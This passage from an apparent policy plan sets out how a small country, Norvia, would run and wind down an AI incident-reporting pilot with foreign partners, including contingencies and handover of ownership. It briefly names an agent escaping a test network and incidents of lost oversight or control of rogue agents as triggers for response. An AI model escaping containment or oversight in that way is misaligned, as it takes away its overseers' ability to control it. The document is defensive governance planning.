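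Some events should stop a pilot immediately, even between decision points. If someone leaks a company's confidential report, the office stops accepting reports until it has found the cause. If the agent gets out of the test network, Norvia ends the test and treats the escape as an incident.

### If a partner withdraws

A partner can stop cooperating without announcing it, and the American institute shows how quickly this could happen. 24-ore's *Qendra amerikane e sigurisë së inteligjencës artificiale do të raportojë*, relaying an Associated Press story, reports that the institute has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. One director lasted only days in April 2026, and the next resigned after a few months. In October, the administration was planning to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials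 to move to White House*, which cites The Information. A foreign government whose agreement depended on those three officials would have had to start again.

Norvia should therefore agree with its partners on job titles and shared phone numbers as well as named people, and ask each partner for two contacts in different offices. If D withdraws in month 5, the reporting pilot is unaffected and the test messages continue with B and C. The others can write the letters D would have written for the evaluation. The exercise loses its best test of night-time contact, so the organisers should start one round at 3 a.m. C's time.

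B's withdrawal would do more damage because B runs the comparison tests. Norvia would use its reserve to hire an outside team to repeat the 60 letters. This would keep the technical check but lose most of the value for coordination, since a contractor can't show that another government's institute trusts the method. The plan can continue with only one partner. If none remains, Norvia should keep the reporting pilot and spend the exercise money on a rehearsal among its own ministries.

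The founding document should also cover what a departing partner does with information it has already received. Thirty days is enough time to return or delete confidential reports, though the partner should be able to keep anything it still needs to protect its own systems.

### If a developer refuses

Developers cannot block the evaluation, but they can refuse to sign a reporting agreement or answer questions about their agents. As a small market, Norvia would be negotiating from a weak position. Even specialist evaluators face what NPR calls a "lopsided power dynamic" with the companies they assess.

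The office can get some of the same information from customers such as banks. Norvia can also make incident reporting a condition of new public contracts, and ask C's government to put questions to the developer based there. The six companies that signed the White House accord pledged to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, so Norvia could ask each for a summary of the findings. The accord doesn't entitle Norvia to these summaries, but requesting them would take very little effort.

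The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, as IFP notes. If it passes, Norvia could receive copies of those reports, provided American law and the developers allow it. Norvia's first-year plan should not depend on the bill, because it might fail.

### If a real incident happens

On 22 October 2026, governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Suppose something similar happens in month 7 of Norvia's plan, a few weeks before the exercise.

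If a real emergency arose, the analysts and the on-call specialist would move to it at once, and the pilot lead would suspend test messages so that nobody mistook one for a real warning. The partners could postpone the exercise by up to four weeks. If the emergency lasted longer than that, they should cancel the exercise and review their response to the emergency instead, using the same questions about who called whom and how long each step took.

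The event might not meet the pilot's trigger, because finding a flaw in software is different from an agent going outside its authorised scope. Cyber-response teams also already have ways to warn each other about flaws. The partners can still use the new line, but they should log whether a warning had already arrived by another route. Otherwise, officials may wrongly credit the pilot with that warning.

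A serious emergency will also put pressure on ministers to make the arrangements permanent before anyone has examined the results. They can extend the line for a few months if they need it, but they should keep the decision scheduled for month 12, because one emergency may show that the contact points work while showing little about near-miss reporting.

### Who owns what after month twelve

| What the pilot leaves | Owner | What it needs |
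|---|---|---|
| Reporting form and trigger | Cyber-response team | A ministerial decision if reporting stays voluntary, a law if it becomes compulsory |
| Confidential reports | AI safety institute | Fresh consent from each firm, or a law that sets out how long the institute may keep them |
| Contact points and test messages | Cyber-response team | An exchange of letters with each partner |
| Sharing of confidential reports abroad | Cyber-response team | A signed agreement, and a change in the law if secrecy rules forbid it |
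| Test letters, code and logs | AI safety institute, with a copy at B | Written terms on who may use or publish them |
| Unfinished repairs | Civil-emergency office | A named official and a budget |
| Protection from penalties | Digital ministry | A law, or the same written promise from every regulator concerned |

The cyber-response team and the institute split ownership because only the response team has staff at night, while the institute is better placed to hold firms' confidential information. This means a report may sit with one while the other needs it. A written rule that every first notice goes immediately to the duty desk would prevent most of these delays.

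Passing a law can take longer than a one-year pilot. The British government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025, and it was still before parliament in October 2026. That month, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the government would consider how the bill and the wider regime could help it identify serious AI incidents and near misses. According to Miller's *Cyber security*, the bill's existing AI clause lets the government gather information about incidents caused by "loss of oversight or control" of an agent, but leaves near misses to voluntary reporting.

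Norvia's draft law should therefore deal with near misses explicitly. It also needs to let the office ask for logs, keep firms' reports confidential and share them with named partners. Lawyers begin drafting in month 9, and ministers can renew the voluntary agreements once, for up to 12 months, while parliament considers the bill.

A law can also give a small institute some stability. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a committee of the House of Representatives advanced a bill in June 2026 that would put the American institute into law. By then, the institute had existed in some form for more than two years without such a law. Legal status would make it harder for a later government to close or reshape the institute quietly, though it would not have stopped the institute's directors from leaving.

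Permanent work may also cost much more than the pilot. Britain's October 2026 budget set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). Norvia would need far less, but its ministers should see a cost estimate for the second year before they vote to continue.

If they decide to stop, the institute has 60 days to delete the confidential reports or return them, and the cyber-response team tells each partner which number to call instead. If they continue, the new owners will already have had some practice, because they take over in month 11 and run the final drill themselves. During that time the pilot team answers their questions but does not take calls.
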